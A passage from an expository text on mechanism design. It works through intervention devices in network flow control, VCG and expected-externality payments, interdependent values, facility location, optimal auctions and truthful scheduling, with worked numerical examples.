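To prevent this, the device must punish any departure from a recommendation, including sending too little. If it responds by filling the server with junk, a liar who disobeys gets nothing, and one who obeys gets 0.506, less than they would get by being honest. The designer can then achieve the benchmark. Canzian uses a similar rule in the two-channel example, where the device jams both channels unless both users do exactly as it recommended.

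In the flow-control model, the device does not need to identify which user deviated, because a deviation by any one user changes the total rate and the device's junk traffic delays everyone. But such a strict rule depends on accurate observation, and *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications* (2011) shows that noisy monitoring can make the best outcome unattainable.

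### Three users

Canzian and colleagues state that the inequality holds for up to three users when the types are 0.1 and 1, but recomputing it gives a different answer. For these types, the inequality reduces to n + s ≤ 3.77. Two users always satisfy it, because n + s is at most 3. With four or more users, n + s is at least 4.3, so a low type always gains by claiming to be high.

With three users, the result depends on the other two:

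| Types of the other two | Utility from honesty ÷ utility from lying |
|---|---|
| Both low | 1.036 |
| One low, one high | 0.983 |
| Both high | 0.950 |

The inequality fails in two of the three cases. Honesty only has to be better on average, but it isn't when both types are equally likely. With capacity 1, a low type then expects 0.509 from lying and 0.505 from honesty, so the gap is positive with three users. The gap would be zero if each user were low with a probability of at least about 0.59, because the case in which honesty is better would then be common enough.

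With three users, though, the gap is less than 0.02% of the benchmark. The device can make honesty the better choice by recommending 0.0052 more than the ideal rate to every user who reports a high type. A low type who lies already has to send more than it wants, and the increase makes lying even less attractive. Because the ideal rates maximise the designer's objective, a change this small barely reduces it.

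### Why closely spaced types are a problem

Types 0.9 and 1 fail the test because they are too close together. Proposition 2 of Canzian and colleagues states that no mechanism reaches the benchmark if the distance between neighbouring types never exceeds some threshold. Continuous types always have others nearby, so the benchmark is out of reach for them. A parallel result holds for trade between two people with continuous private values.

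The proof constructs a profitable lie:

1. Pick a user and a type for which equilibrium usage without the device exceeds the ideal, whatever the others' types. A6 provides one.
2. Suppose the others keep to their ideal usage, which is no higher than their equilibrium usage. By A5, this user's best level is then at least its own equilibrium usage, so it wants more than its ideal amount.
3. By A3, a slightly higher report brings a recommendation to use slightly more. If the exaggeration is small enough, the new amount does not overshoot the user's best level, and by A4 the user is better off.
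4. If some other possible type lies within that distance, the user can claim to be that type. The second requirement of Proposition 1 then fails.

The designer could remove the temptation by recommending less to the higher type. But users who really are of that type would then get less than their ideal amount, and the designer would lose value whenever they appeared.

The lie may also change what the device recommends to the others, which Step 3 leaves out. In flow control, a higher report makes the others send less, which helps the liar, so the conclusion holds. The six assumptions do not guarantee this in general, and a counterexample is easy to construct.

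Suppose two users have independent types between 1 and 2, drawn from the same continuous distribution. A user's utility is t·d − d²/2 minus the other's usage, where t is the user's type and d is the user's own usage. The designer wants each user's usage to be as close as possible to half its own type plus (q² − m)/8, where q is the other user's type and m is the average of the squared types. This example satisfies all six assumptions. If everyone obeys, a user of type t who reports r expects a utility of tr/2 − r²/4 plus a constant, which is highest when r = t. Users therefore do best by reporting honestly, and a strong enough device reaches the benchmark even though types are continuous. A higher report lets the other user consume more, which discourages exaggeration. Proposition 2 needs the further condition that a higher report does not harm the liar through the others' usage.

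In flow control, the gap between the low and high types must be larger when there are more users, or low types will not report honestly. Suppose the low type is 0.1 and both types are equally likely. The high type must then be at least about 0.44 with two users and at least about 1.08 with three, so the value of 1 in the published example is slightly too low. The ideal rates fall as more users share the server. Each user is then further below the rate it wants, so a given exaggeration is more tempting.

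### Two simpler mechanisms

Canzian and colleagues show that even when the designer cannot reach the benchmark, at least one optimal plan never uses punishment, as long as the designer cares only about the users' utilities and the device is strong enough. If a plan punished honest users, the designer could give them the same utilities by recommending lower usage and leaving the device idle. The best recommendations are still hard to find, so Canzian and colleagues propose two mechanisms that are easier to compute.

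The first comes from an algorithm that starts with the ideal rates. It raises certain recommendations in small steps towards the rates users would choose in equilibrium without a device, until no type would gain by lying. The flow-control version raises the rate that goes with the tempting false report, which is the same change that restores honesty in the example with three users.

A user can gain by lying even when all the recommendations are at the equilibrium rates, because the lie also changes the others' recommendations. With two users, capacity 1 and equally likely types 0.9 and 1, a user of type 0.9 who gets the equilibrium rate expects a payoff of 0.124 from honesty and 0.128 from claiming type 1, which makes the other user send less. Canzian and colleagues overlook this when they argue that the algorithm must eventually succeed. They reason that at the equilibrium rates everyone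 would already be making the best response to the others, so nobody could gain by lying. A designer who uses the algorithm should therefore check the final plan for profitable lies.

The second mechanism does not use reports and recommends the same rate to everyone. It suits networks where users cannot communicate with the device or where reporting is costly. Costly reporting is also a problem for the usual theory, because the revelation principle assumes that reporting is free. *Intervention with Private Information, Imperfect Monitoring and Costly Communication* (2013), by the same five researchers, allows for costs and noise in communication and offers a simpler mechanism for when the best one is too hard to build.

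Canzian and colleagues compared the two mechanisms for 2 to 16 users, with equally likely types of 0.1 and 1 and a capacity of 5 megabits per second. The algorithm's plan did better with fewer than eight users, and the common rate did better with eight or more. The expected delay grew almost in proportion to the number of users under the algorithm's plan but stayed low and nearly constant under the common rate.

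They explain the success of the common rate by noting that a manager can predict the mix of types more accurately in a large group, so reports matter less. This explains only part of it. Their formulas give the following values for a capacity of 1:

| Users | Benchmark | No device, as % of benchmark | Common rate, as % of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.352 | 95% | 84% |
| 8 | 0.163 | 61% | 81% |
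| 16 | 0.108 | 42% | 81% |

The common rate gets no closer to the benchmark as the group grows, and levels off at about 81% of it. Even a manager who knew exactly how many users were of each type would lose value by giving a download and a video call the same rate. The common rate looks better in large groups because the alternatives get worse. With eight users and no device, for example, the total rate exceeds capacity whenever six or more are high types, and everyone's utility drops to zero.

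With two users, the common rate does worse than having no device. The rate is 0.132, which is more than a low type wants to send, so the device must again punish underuse. With eight users, the rate is 0.040, and even low types want to send more.

The two mechanisms also respond differently to how likely each type is. Canzian and colleagues fixed the number of users at four and varied the probability of a low type from 0 to 1. The algorithm's shortfall changed little, because its plan has to give every type a reason to report honestly, however rare that type is. The common rate did worst when the types were about equally likely. It reached the benchmark when only one type could occur, since the manager then had nothing to learn from reports.

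## Payments that align agents with total welfare

The users of a shared server misreport because each cares about its own traffic, while the manager cares about everyone's. If every agent shared the designer's objective, the designer could match the outcome of compliant agents without punishing anyone. Game theorists call a game in which all players have the same objective a common-interest game.

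To prove this, suppose all agents follow the plan worth B, and some type of some agent could gain by lying, disobeying or both. The designer could have ordered that behaviour from compliant agents as part of a different plan. The agent's gain is also the designer's gain, so the different plan would be worth more than B. But B is the most any plan is worth, so no such gain exists.

Andrew McLennan applied this argument to voting in 1998. Suppose three jurors all want the correct verdict. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each juror has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Conviction requires three guilty votes. If all three vote according to their hints, the verdict is right 65.8% of the time. One juror can do better by always voting guilty, because that juror's vote matters only when the other two have voted guilty, and two hints of guilt outweigh one of innocence.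 The verdict is then right 70% of the time, the most the jurors can achieve under this rule without communicating. A mediator who collects the hints and recommends votes can reach the benchmark of 78.4%, since no juror has a reason to mislead the mediator.

The argument doesn't rule out bad equilibria. For example, if two jurors always vote to acquit, the third cannot change the verdict. The argument also doesn't cover plans other than the best one. Milchtaich (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games*, shows that even when players share one objective, sustaining a particular outcome may require hiding information from them. A player who learned what the mediator would have told its other types might infer the others' moves and then prefer a different action.

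### Charging agents for their effect on others

Agents rarely share the designer's objective, but payments can make them behave as if they did. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves used payments to make a firm's division managers act as a team. William Vickrey had found the same principle for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke for public goods in 1971, so economists call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

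Suppose the designer wants the highest total utility, and agent i's utility is uᵢ(x, tᵢ) plus any money it receives. The designer collects reports r, chooses the x\*(r) that maximises the sum of reported utilities, and pays agent i

pᵢ(r) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x\*(r), rⱼ) − hᵢ(r₋ᵢ)

The sum is what the others say the decision is worth to them. The term hᵢ can be any function of the others' reports. Agent i therefore ends up with

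uᵢ(x\*(r), tᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x\*(r), rⱼ) − hᵢ(r₋ᵢ)

Agent i cannot influence the last term. The rest is total utility, calculated from i's true type and the others' reports. If i is honest, the designer chooses x to maximise this amount, so no lie can do better. This holds whatever the others report, true or not. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, and agents need no beliefs about one another.

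Clarke's version sets hᵢ to the highest total the others could have had without i. Each agent then pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

For example, a town must decide whether to open a lane to traffic. Two shops would each gain $10 or $40, and a resident would lose $30 or $60. All these figures are private, independent and equally likely. If the town simply added up the claims, the shops would always claim $40 and the resident $60. The lane would always open, for an average total gain of $5. Compliant agents would let the town open it only when the gains exceed the loss, so the benchmark is $13.75. Clarke's charges are:

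| Shops' gains | Resident's loss | Lane | Total gain | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $10 | $30 | closed | $0 | resident, $20 |
| $10 and $10 | $60 | closed | $0 | resident, $20 |
| $40 and $10 | $30 | open | $20 | the $40 shop, $20 |
| $40 and $10 | $60 | closed | $0 | resident, $50 |
| $40 and $40 | $30 | open | $50 | nobody |
| $40 and $40 | $60 | open | $20 | each shop, $20 |

The rows in which the shops' gains differ are twice as likely as the others. In the third row, the lane would stay closed without the $40 shop, because the other shop's $10 gain is less than the resident's $30 loss. Opening the lane leaves the other shop and the resident $20 worse off in total, so the $40 shop pays $20. If its true gain were only $10, claiming $40 would make it pay $20 for a $10 gain.

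The town reaches the benchmark, but it collects $27.50 on average, twice the total gain. If the shops and the resident don't get this money back, they are on average $13.75 worse off than if the lane had stayed closed. The town could return a fixed $27.50 each time, but it would then run a surplus in some cases and a deficit in others.

No choice of the terms hᵢ balances the budget in every case. With three agents, balance requires the three terms to add up to twice the total gain. The eight combinations of gains and losses split into four with an even number of large figures (a gain of $40 or a loss of $60) and four with an odd number. Because hᵢ ignores agent i's own report, its values have the same sum over both groups. Balance in every case would therefore require the total gains to have the same sum over both groups, but they sum to $50 over the even group and $60 over the odd one.

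Using a different payment formula usually doesn't help either. Green and Laffont showed, and Holmström later proved more generally, that if the possible utilities vary smoothly enough, only payments of the VCG form make honesty a dominant strategy in a mechanism that always chooses the decision with the highest total welfare.

### Payments that sum to zero

The budget can balance if honesty only has to be best on average. d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, found a suitable payment rule, as did Kenneth Arrow independently. Under their *expected-externality mechanism*, each agent faces the average effect of its report on the others, calculated before anyone knows what the others will report:

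gᵢ(rᵢ) = expected value of Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x\*(rᵢ, t₋ᵢ), tⱼ)

Agent i receives gᵢ(rᵢ) and pays an equal share of what each of the other agents receives:

pᵢ(r) = gᵢ(rᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ(rⱼ)

The other n − 1 agents together fund each gᵢ, so the payments sum to zero. Agent i cannot influence the amount it contributes to the other agents' payments. Its expected utility plus gᵢ equals the expected total utility, which is highest when agent i reports honestly.

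In the lane example, g is $2.50 for a shop that claims a gain of $10 and −$7.50 for one that claims $40, so the higher claim costs the shop $10. It also raises the chance that the lane opens from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth $5 to a shop that would gain $10 and $20 to one that would gain $40. Both types of shop therefore do best by reporting honestly. For the resident, g is $45 if she claims a loss of $30 and $20 if she claims $60, so the higher claim costs her $25. It also lowers the chance that the lane opens from 3/4 to 1/4, which is worth $15 to her if her true loss is $30 and $30 if it is $60, so she too does best by reporting honestly.

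If the shops would gain $40 and $10 and the resident would lose $30, the shops pay $31.25 and $16.25, and the resident receives the whole $47.50. The town reaches the benchmark and keeps no money.

Unlike VCG, this mechanism requires the town to know the probabilities. Whether agents report honestly also depends on their beliefs. A $40 shop that learned the lane would open anyway would claim $10 and save $10. The formula for gᵢ works only if every type of agent i has the same beliefs about the others, which is the case when types are independent. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition very restrictive and prove that balanced payments also exist under a weaker one when there are finitely many types.

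The town must also be able to require participation, because a shop that would gain only $10 expects to lose $10 from the scheme as a whole and would stay out if it could. Balancing the budget while keeping participation voluntary is harder.

### Hidden actions after and before the reports

VCG payments depend on what agents report, so they don't deter an agent from doing harm after the reports are in. Suppose one shop can save $5 once the lane is open by taking deliveries at night, which costs the resident another $15. A strategic shop would do this, unlike a compliant one, because the town has already calculated the shop's charge and cannot see the deliveries. The total gain is then $10 lower whenever the lane opens, even though the shop reported its type honestly.

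Groves designed payments based on reports that lead managers to be both honest and obedient, but he had to assume that a manager's decision affects only that manager's own division. Under that assumption, a manager who makes a bad decision bears the whole loss.

When agents' later actions do affect one another, they may not even report truthfully. Koch (2020), in *Implementation with Ex Post Hidden Actions*, studies firms that bid for licences to enter a market and then choose how much to produce. A licence's value to a firm depends on how much its rivals will produce, which the designer cannot control. Koch shows that VCG need not be truthful here, even when the competition that follows has a single equilibrium. A truthful mechanism can maximise consumers' gains in this market, but no truthful mechanism can maximise the firms' total profit.

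Harm that an agent does before the reports is easier to deal with, because the victims' reports will reflect it, but the choice of hᵢ then matters. Under Clarke's charges, the resident expects to end up with −$36.25, counting both traffic and payments. If she could secretly make sure, at no cost to herself, that one shop would gain only $10 from the lane, she would expect −$30, although the average total gain would fall from $13.75 to $5. When she blocks the lane, she pays what the shops would have gained from it, so she benefits when they stand to gain less.

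The remedy is to make hᵢ a fixed fee that doesn't depend on anyone's report. The resident's payoff is then the total gain minus the fee, and the sabotage would cost her $8.75. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*, show that Clarke's version almost always fails to induce efficient actions when agents can affect the probabilities of one another's types. If agents can shift these probabilities in every direction, the fixed-fee version is the only payment rule that works. If each agent's action affects only its own type, payments need to match VCG only on average, so the expected-externality mechanism also induces efficient actions.

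### Values that depend on others' information

So far, each agent has known everything there is to know about its own payoff. But a firm bidding for an oil field may have a geological survey that would change its rivals' estimates of the field's value. Economists call such values *interdependent*. VCG can then give agents a reason to misreport, because the designer calculates an agent's effect on others partly from that agent's own report.

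Suppose only one shop wants the lane open. It knows its own gain, and only it knows how noisy the traffic would be and so how much the resident would lose. The gain and the loss are independent and uniformly distributed between $0 and $100. With a compliant shop, the town would open the lane whenever the gain exceeded the loss, raising total welfare by an average of $16.67. If the town charges a strategic shop for the loss it reports, the shop will report a loss of $0.

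No other payment based on reports reaches the benchmark:

1. Two shops with the same gain but different noise levels have identical preferences and can send the same reports, so they must end up with the same expected payoff.
2. The shop's payoff therefore depends only on its gain. When the gain rises by a dollar, the payoff rises by the probability that the lane opens.
3. That probability must then also depend only on the gain, except at particular values that together have probability zero. The town cannot make use of the noise level.

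The town does best by charging $50, the average loss. The shop then opens the lane when its gain is above $50. The average total gain is $12.50, and the gap is $4.17.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) prove in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that this problem is nearly universal when agents' information has several independent dimensions. Their result doesn't rely on budget balance or voluntary participation, so unlimited outside money would not help.

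It also covers information that matters to its owner. Suppose a firm knows the quality of two possible sites for a port. Each point of quality at site A is worth $1 to the firm and $3 to everyone together, including the firm. Each point at site B is worth $1 to the firm and $2 to everyone. A firm that rates both sites at 10 is indifferent between them, and so is a firm that rates both at 20. As with the noise, the designer cannot in general treat the two firms differently. But the first firm's information makes site A worth $10 more in total than site B, and the second firm's makes it worth $20 more. If the other agents' information makes site B worth $15 more, the port should go to site B in the first case and site A in the second.

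A mechanism can therefore be efficient only if the agent trades off the two kinds of information at the same rate as society does. In the port example, the agent's rate is 1:1 and society's is 3:2. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the two rates are equal when an agent's information affects only that agent or affects everyone equally, but that otherwise they differ for almost all parameter values.

If each agent's information is a single number, the designer can more often find payments that align agents with total welfare. In an auction where each of two bidders values the object at its own signal plus half the other's, signals of 40 and 20 give values of $50 and $40, so the first bidder should win. The auctioneer should charge the winner what the object would be worth to it if its signal were just high enough to win, which is 20 + 10 = $30. This price doesn't depend on the winner's report.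 If the winner paid the loser's value, the first bidder could report 21 instead of 40, still win, and cut the price from $40 to $30.50.

Jehiel and Moldovanu extend this solution to other decisions. It works if the outcomes whose value to an agent rises most with that agent's signal are also those whose total value rises most with it. If each bidder valued the object at its own signal plus *twice* the other's, the bidder with the lower signal would value it more and should win. No payment can bring that about, because a higher signal would make a bidder want the object more but less likely to get it.

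### Payments based on realised outcomes

In the noise example, the town could solve the problem by waiting until the lane is open, when the resident knows how much she has lost. If the shop has to pay that amount, it wants the lane open exactly when its gain exceeds her loss, and the town reaches the benchmark of $16.67.

Claudio Mezzetti turned this idea into a general two-stage mechanism in 2004. Agents first report their information, and the designer chooses the outcome. Each agent then observes and reports its own payoff, and the designer pays each agent the sum of the others' reported payoffs minus a fixed amount. If the others are honest, each agent's utility is the realised total minus a constant, so the agents play a common-interest game. Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem does not apply because it assumes that payments depend only on the initial reports.

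The same payments deter hidden actions whose effects appear before the designer finalizes the payments. The shop that takes deliveries at night saves $5, but the resident reports an extra loss of $15, which the designer deducts from the shop's payment. An agent also can't gain by lying and then disobeying, because no combination of the two can raise total welfare above the benchmark.

One weakness is that, in the second round of reports, an agent's statement about its own payoff affects only what the others receive, so the agent has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* (2013) modifies the payments so that telling the truth is strictly better. Participation remains a problem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example in which Mezzetti's mechanism never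 guarantees voluntary trade. Waiting for payoffs may also be impractical, since the profits from a telecommunications licence, for example, can take decades to arrive.

A designer who can observe the total directly doesn't need the second round. Groves considers paying each manager a salary plus a share of the organisation's realised profit. This requires less information than payments based on reports, but a manager's pay falls when colleagues make bad decisions. In Groves's model, any positive share aligns managers with total profit, because they care only about their pay. If they also dislike effort, a manager with a 10% share gives that dislike ten times too much weight relative to profit. To correct this, the designer would have to give every manager the whole of any extra profit, and the inability to fund those payments from the profit itself is the central difficulty with sharing rules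 in teams.

### Money, wealth and the designer's objective

All these payments rely on utility being linear in money. An agent who receives a dollar for every dollar of benefit to others must value it exactly as much as a dollar of benefit to itself, whatever the outcome and however rich the agent is. An agent who dislikes risk does not value money this way, and might misreport to make its payments more predictable, even if that lowers them on average.

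Agents must also be able to pay. Under the expected-externality mechanism, a shop that would gain $10 owes $21.25 when the other shop would also gain $10 and the resident would lose $30. It owes this even though the lane stays closed, so a shop with only $15 to spend could not take part.

The payments make each agent care about the sum of utilities, which is useful only to a designer who wants to maximise that sum. A seller who wants revenue has a different objective, and so does the network manager in the flow-control problem.

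## How the designer's objective changes the answer

Both the best plan for compliant agents and the lies that would benefit strategic agents depend on the designer's objective. Two designers could therefore have the same tools and face the same agents, yet only one could match the outcome it would get if the agents were compliant.

### The median and the mean

Suppose three people live along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 0 and 9, and the town will build one library on it. Each wants the library as close to home as possible. The town has to ask them where they live and can't use payments.

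If the town wants to minimise the total distance to the library, it should build at the median address, kilometre 0. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because a resident can move the median only by claiming to live on the other side of it, which pushes the library further from home. The gap between the outcomes with strategic and compliant residents is therefore zero.

If the town wants to minimise the sum of the *squared* distances, which gives more weight to long journeys, it should build at the mean address, kilometre 3. The sum is then 9 + 9 + 36 = 54. But the third resident can claim to live at kilometre 27, which moves the mean to her true address, kilometre 9, and raises the sum to 162.

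This plan fails even when residents are uncertain about the others. A resident who thinks the mean will probably fall short of her home gains by reporting an address slightly beyond it, as long as the possible addresses are close enough together. Because the mean is the only location that minimises squared distance, the gap is positive by the test for a zero gap.

If the town used the mean anyway, strategic residents would turn it into a kind of median. Suppose the town accepts only addresses from 0 to 9, and the residents live at 0, 4 and 5 and know one another's addresses. In equilibrium they report 0, 3 and 9, and the library goes to kilometre 4 instead of the true mean, 3. Whatever the true addresses, the equilibrium location is the median of the three homes and two fixed points at kilometres 3 and 6.

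*Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) restates Hervé Moulin's result about rules for choosing a location on a line. If a rule treats n agents alike, never picks a location that everyone could improve on, and makes honesty a dominant strategy, it selects the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed "phantom" reports. The designer can choose the phantoms, but no choice of them yields the mean.

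The town can still keep the sum of squares within a fixed factor of the smallest possible. *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) shows that this factor is 2 for the median, and that no other deterministic honest rule guarantees a smaller one. A lottery lowers the factor to 1.5, the lowest possible for any honest rule. The town builds at the mean with probability 1/2, and otherwise at the address of a resident drawn at random. If the third resident claims kilometre 27, the mean moves 6 kilometres closer to her home, which reduces her expected distance by 3 kilometres. But with probability 1/6 the town draws her name and builds 18 kilometres from her home, which adds 3 kilometres to her expected distance, so she gains nothing by lying.

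A town that cares only about the longest journey would want the midpoint between the two outermost homes, but the third resident could move that point to her home by claiming to live at kilometre 18. Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz found that the best deterministic honest rule for this objective also has a factor of 2. The median again does as well as any such rule. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) proves that this holds for the median across a family of objectives, from total distance to longest distance.

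A deterministic honest rule can always minimise total distance only because the residents live on a line. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (2020) shows that no such rule always does so if they live in a plane.

### Without a line

The median works because the residents' preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each resident has an ideal point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose instead that three voters choose a school budget of 0, 5 or 9, and the town picks the median of their stated favourites. Their true favourites are 0, 5 and 9, so the budget is 5 if they all report truthfully. But the voter who favours 9 would rather have no public school and low taxes than pay for a mediocre one. She can claim to favour 0, which moves the median from 5, her worst outcome, to 0, her second choice.

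If agents may rank the alternatives in any order, the designer can achieve hardly any objective. In *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, Mishra and Sen (2010) give a version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for rules that use no money and can produce at least three outcomes. If honesty is a dominant strategy for every possible ranking, such a rule must be dictatorial, meaning that it always picks one particular agent's favourite. A designer who wants anything else has to restrict the possible preferences, settle for honesty that is best only on average, or use payments.

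### Selling one object for welfare or for revenue

Now the designer can use payments. Two bidders want one object, which is worth nothing to the seller. Their values are independent, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A seller who wants to maximise welfare gives the object to the bidder who values it more. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, which is the benchmark. A second-price auction reaches this benchmark. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, which is Clarke's charge.

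Suppose the seller wants to maximize revenue instead. Compliant bidders would pay whatever the seller asked, so revenue has a benchmark only if something limits the payments. The usual limit is that no type of bidder may expect to lose by taking part. Compliant bidders then reveal their values, and the seller charges the bidder with the higher value that full amount, so the benchmark is again 2/3. But strategic bidders would understate their values, and *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) shows how much revenue the seller must give up to stop them.

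Let Q(v) be the probability that a bidder with value v wins, and U(v) its expected gain if it is honest. If this bidder claims a lower value s, it wins as often as a bidder with value s and pays the same, but each win is worth v − s more to it. Honesty therefore requires

U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s) · Q(s)

A bidder with value s must not gain by claiming v either, so U(s) ≥ U(v) − (v − s) · Q(v). Together, the two conditions give

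(v − s) · Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s) · Q(v)

Two things follow. Q(v) must be at least Q(s), so bidders with higher values win at least as often. And as s approaches v, both bounds on the slope of U approach Q(v), so adding up the small steps from 0 gives

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(s) ds

The integral is the *information rent*, the gain the seller must leave a bidder so that it does not lie. It depends only on who wins. Once the seller has decided who wins and set U(0) to zero, the payment rule can't change the average revenue. In an all-pay auction, for instance, even the loser pays its bid, so bidders bid less, and two bidders still pay 1/3 in total on average, as in a second-price auction.

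The seller can reduce the rents only by selling less often. Selling to a bidder with value s adds to the rent of every type above s. If F is the probability that a value is at most s, and f is the density of values at s, then the sale brings in s and costs (1 − F(s))/f(s) in extra rent. Myerson's formula for what the sale is worth to the seller, now known as the *virtual value*, is the difference:

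s − (1 − F(s))/f(s)

For uniform values, the virtual value is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. Average revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner, so the seller maximizes revenue by selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeping the object if every virtual value is negative. A second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2 does this here.

*AGTA Tutorial 8 Solutions* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh, calculates the expected revenue. With probability 1/4, both bidders' values are below 1/2 and the seller gets nothing. With probability 1/2, exactly one is above 1/2 and that bidder pays 1/2. With probability 1/4, both are above 1/2 and the winner pays 2/3 on average. The expected revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

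| | Value created | Bidders' rents | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant bidders | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Second-price auction | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The same with a minimum price of 1/2 | 7/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 |

The gap is therefore 1/4. The bidders' rents account for 1/6 of it, and the remaining 1/12 is value lost because the seller refuses to sell when both bidders have low values. A seller who wants revenue may also sell to the bidder with the lower value. Suppose the second bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1.5, so that its virtual value is 2s − 1.5. If the bidders' values are 0.7 and 0.8, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.1, and the first bidder wins. This handicap discourages the second bidder from understating high values.

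Adding bidders narrows the revenue gap faster than improving the auction's design does. With three bidders and no minimum price, average revenue is 1/2, more than the best auction can raise from two bidders. With n bidders, a second-price auction with no minimum price falls short of the revenue benchmark by only 1/(n + 1). The bidders' rents also depend on their values being independent, since a seller can sometimes extract the full surplus when values are correlated.

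Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*, distinguish a seller of this kind from a planner who wants a firm to produce the right quantity and doesn't care about payments. The planner needs only some payment rule that makes it optimal for the firm to report honestly under the benchmark plan, whereas the seller counts the payments needed for honest reporting as a cost.

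### Which plans payments can make honest

In the auction, unrestricted payments can get bidders to report their values honestly exactly when the plan is *monotone*, meaning that a higher value never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. The same is true more generally when a single number ranks an agent's types by how much they would pay for a little more of something.

An agent's information often has more dimensions. A 1987 theorem by Jean-Charles Rochet covers those cases. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, restates it. Let x(t) be the outcome that the plan assigns to type t of an agent, with the other agents' reports held fixed, and let u(x, t) be its value to that type. Some payment rule makes the plan honest if and only if, for every cycle of types t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, t₁,

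Σ u(x(tⱼ), tⱼ₊₁) ≤ Σ u(x(tⱼ), tⱼ)

In words, passing the outcomes round the cycle must not raise their total value to the types. Rochet calls this condition *cyclical monotonicity*.

The inequality is necessary because it follows from adding up, around the cycle, the conditions that each type doesn't gain by claiming to be its neighbour. Every payment appears once on each side of the sum and cancels. If the inequality holds for every cycle, the designer can build the payments from the agent's temptations. The designer picks a starting type and charges for each outcome the largest total temptation along any chain of types from the starting type to that outcome. These charges are finite because no cycle has positive total temptation.

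For example, an employer wants to assign a worker to the shift on which the worker is most productive. There are three types of worker, who value the shifts as follows:

| | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | $20 | $30 | $0 |
| Type 2 | $0 | $20 | $30 |
| Type 3 | $30 | $0 | $20 |

Type 1 is most productive in the morning, type 2 in the afternoon and type 3 at night, but the plan gives each type its second-best shift. Every pair of types passes the test, because their two shifts are worth $40 in total as assigned and $30 if the types swap. But if all three types move to their best shifts, the total rises from $60 to $90. No payments can prevent lying, because the afternoon would have to cost at least $10 more than the morning, the night at least $10 more than the afternoon, and the morning at least $10 more than the night, which is impossible.

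Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that checking pairs is enough if there are finitely many outcomes and the possible types form a convex set, so that any mixture of two types is also possible. The three isolated types in the example don't form a convex set.

A plan that maximises total welfare always passes, because VCG payments make it honest. Other objectives have no such guarantee.

### Scheduling jobs so that the last one finishes soonest

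Suppose a designer has to divide jobs among n machines. Each machine belongs to a different firm, which loses $1 for every hour the machine runs and knows how fast the machine works. If the designer wants to minimise the total running time, VCG payments let the designer match the outcome of compliant firms. Computer scientists have instead studied a designer who wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen posed this problem in 1999, in the work that founded algorithmic mechanism design. They call a mechanism truthful if honesty is a dominant strategy.

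If the machines differ only in speed and the designer knows the size of each job, each firm's private information is one number, its machine's speed. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, credit Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos with showing that the designer can then reach the optimum, given enough computing power to find it.

For example, suppose there are four jobs, of sizes 3, 3, 2 and 2, and machine A takes an hour per unit. If machine B is equally fast, each should get 5 units, and both finish after five hours. If B takes two hours per unit, it should get 3 units, and the last job finishes after seven hours. The slower type of B gets less work, so the plan is monotone. Paying B between $2 and $4 more for the larger load gives both types an incentive to report their speed truthfully.

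This works in general if the designer breaks ties between equally good schedules in a fixed order. Suppose a machine became slower and the designer gave it more work. The machine could have finished its old, smaller load before the new deadline, so the old schedule would still be optimal and the deadline would not have moved. The new schedule would also have met that deadline at the machine's original speed. Both schedules would therefore have been optimal at both speeds, and the fixed order would have picked the same one each time, which contradicts the assumption that the machine got more work.

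The answer changes if the machines are *unrelated*, meaning that each has its own running time for every job. Suppose there are two machines and four jobs, and each job takes an hour on either machine. The optimal plan gives each machine two jobs. Now suppose machine 1 can do its two assigned jobs in zero hours but needs 1.01 hours for each of the others. The optimal plan then also gives it one of machine 2's jobs, so that everything finishes after 1.01 hours instead of 2.

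No payments can give the firm an incentive to report truthfully under this plan. With the original type of machine 1, the firm must not gain from taking the third job, so the extra payment for it can be at most $1. With the new type, the firm must be willing to take the job, so the extra payment must be at least $1.01. The designer wants to give the new type more work because it has time to spare, but the job now costs the firm more.

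The designer could fall back on VCG, which gives each job to the machine that does it fastest, but the jobs can then finish much later than necessary. Suppose there are n machines and n jobs, and one machine takes an hour per job while the others take slightly longer. VCG gives all the jobs to the fastest machine, which needs n hours, but giving each machine one job would take little more than an hour. VCG's finishing time is never more than n times the best possible, because VCG minimises the total running time across machines, and in the best schedule that total is at most n times the finishing time.

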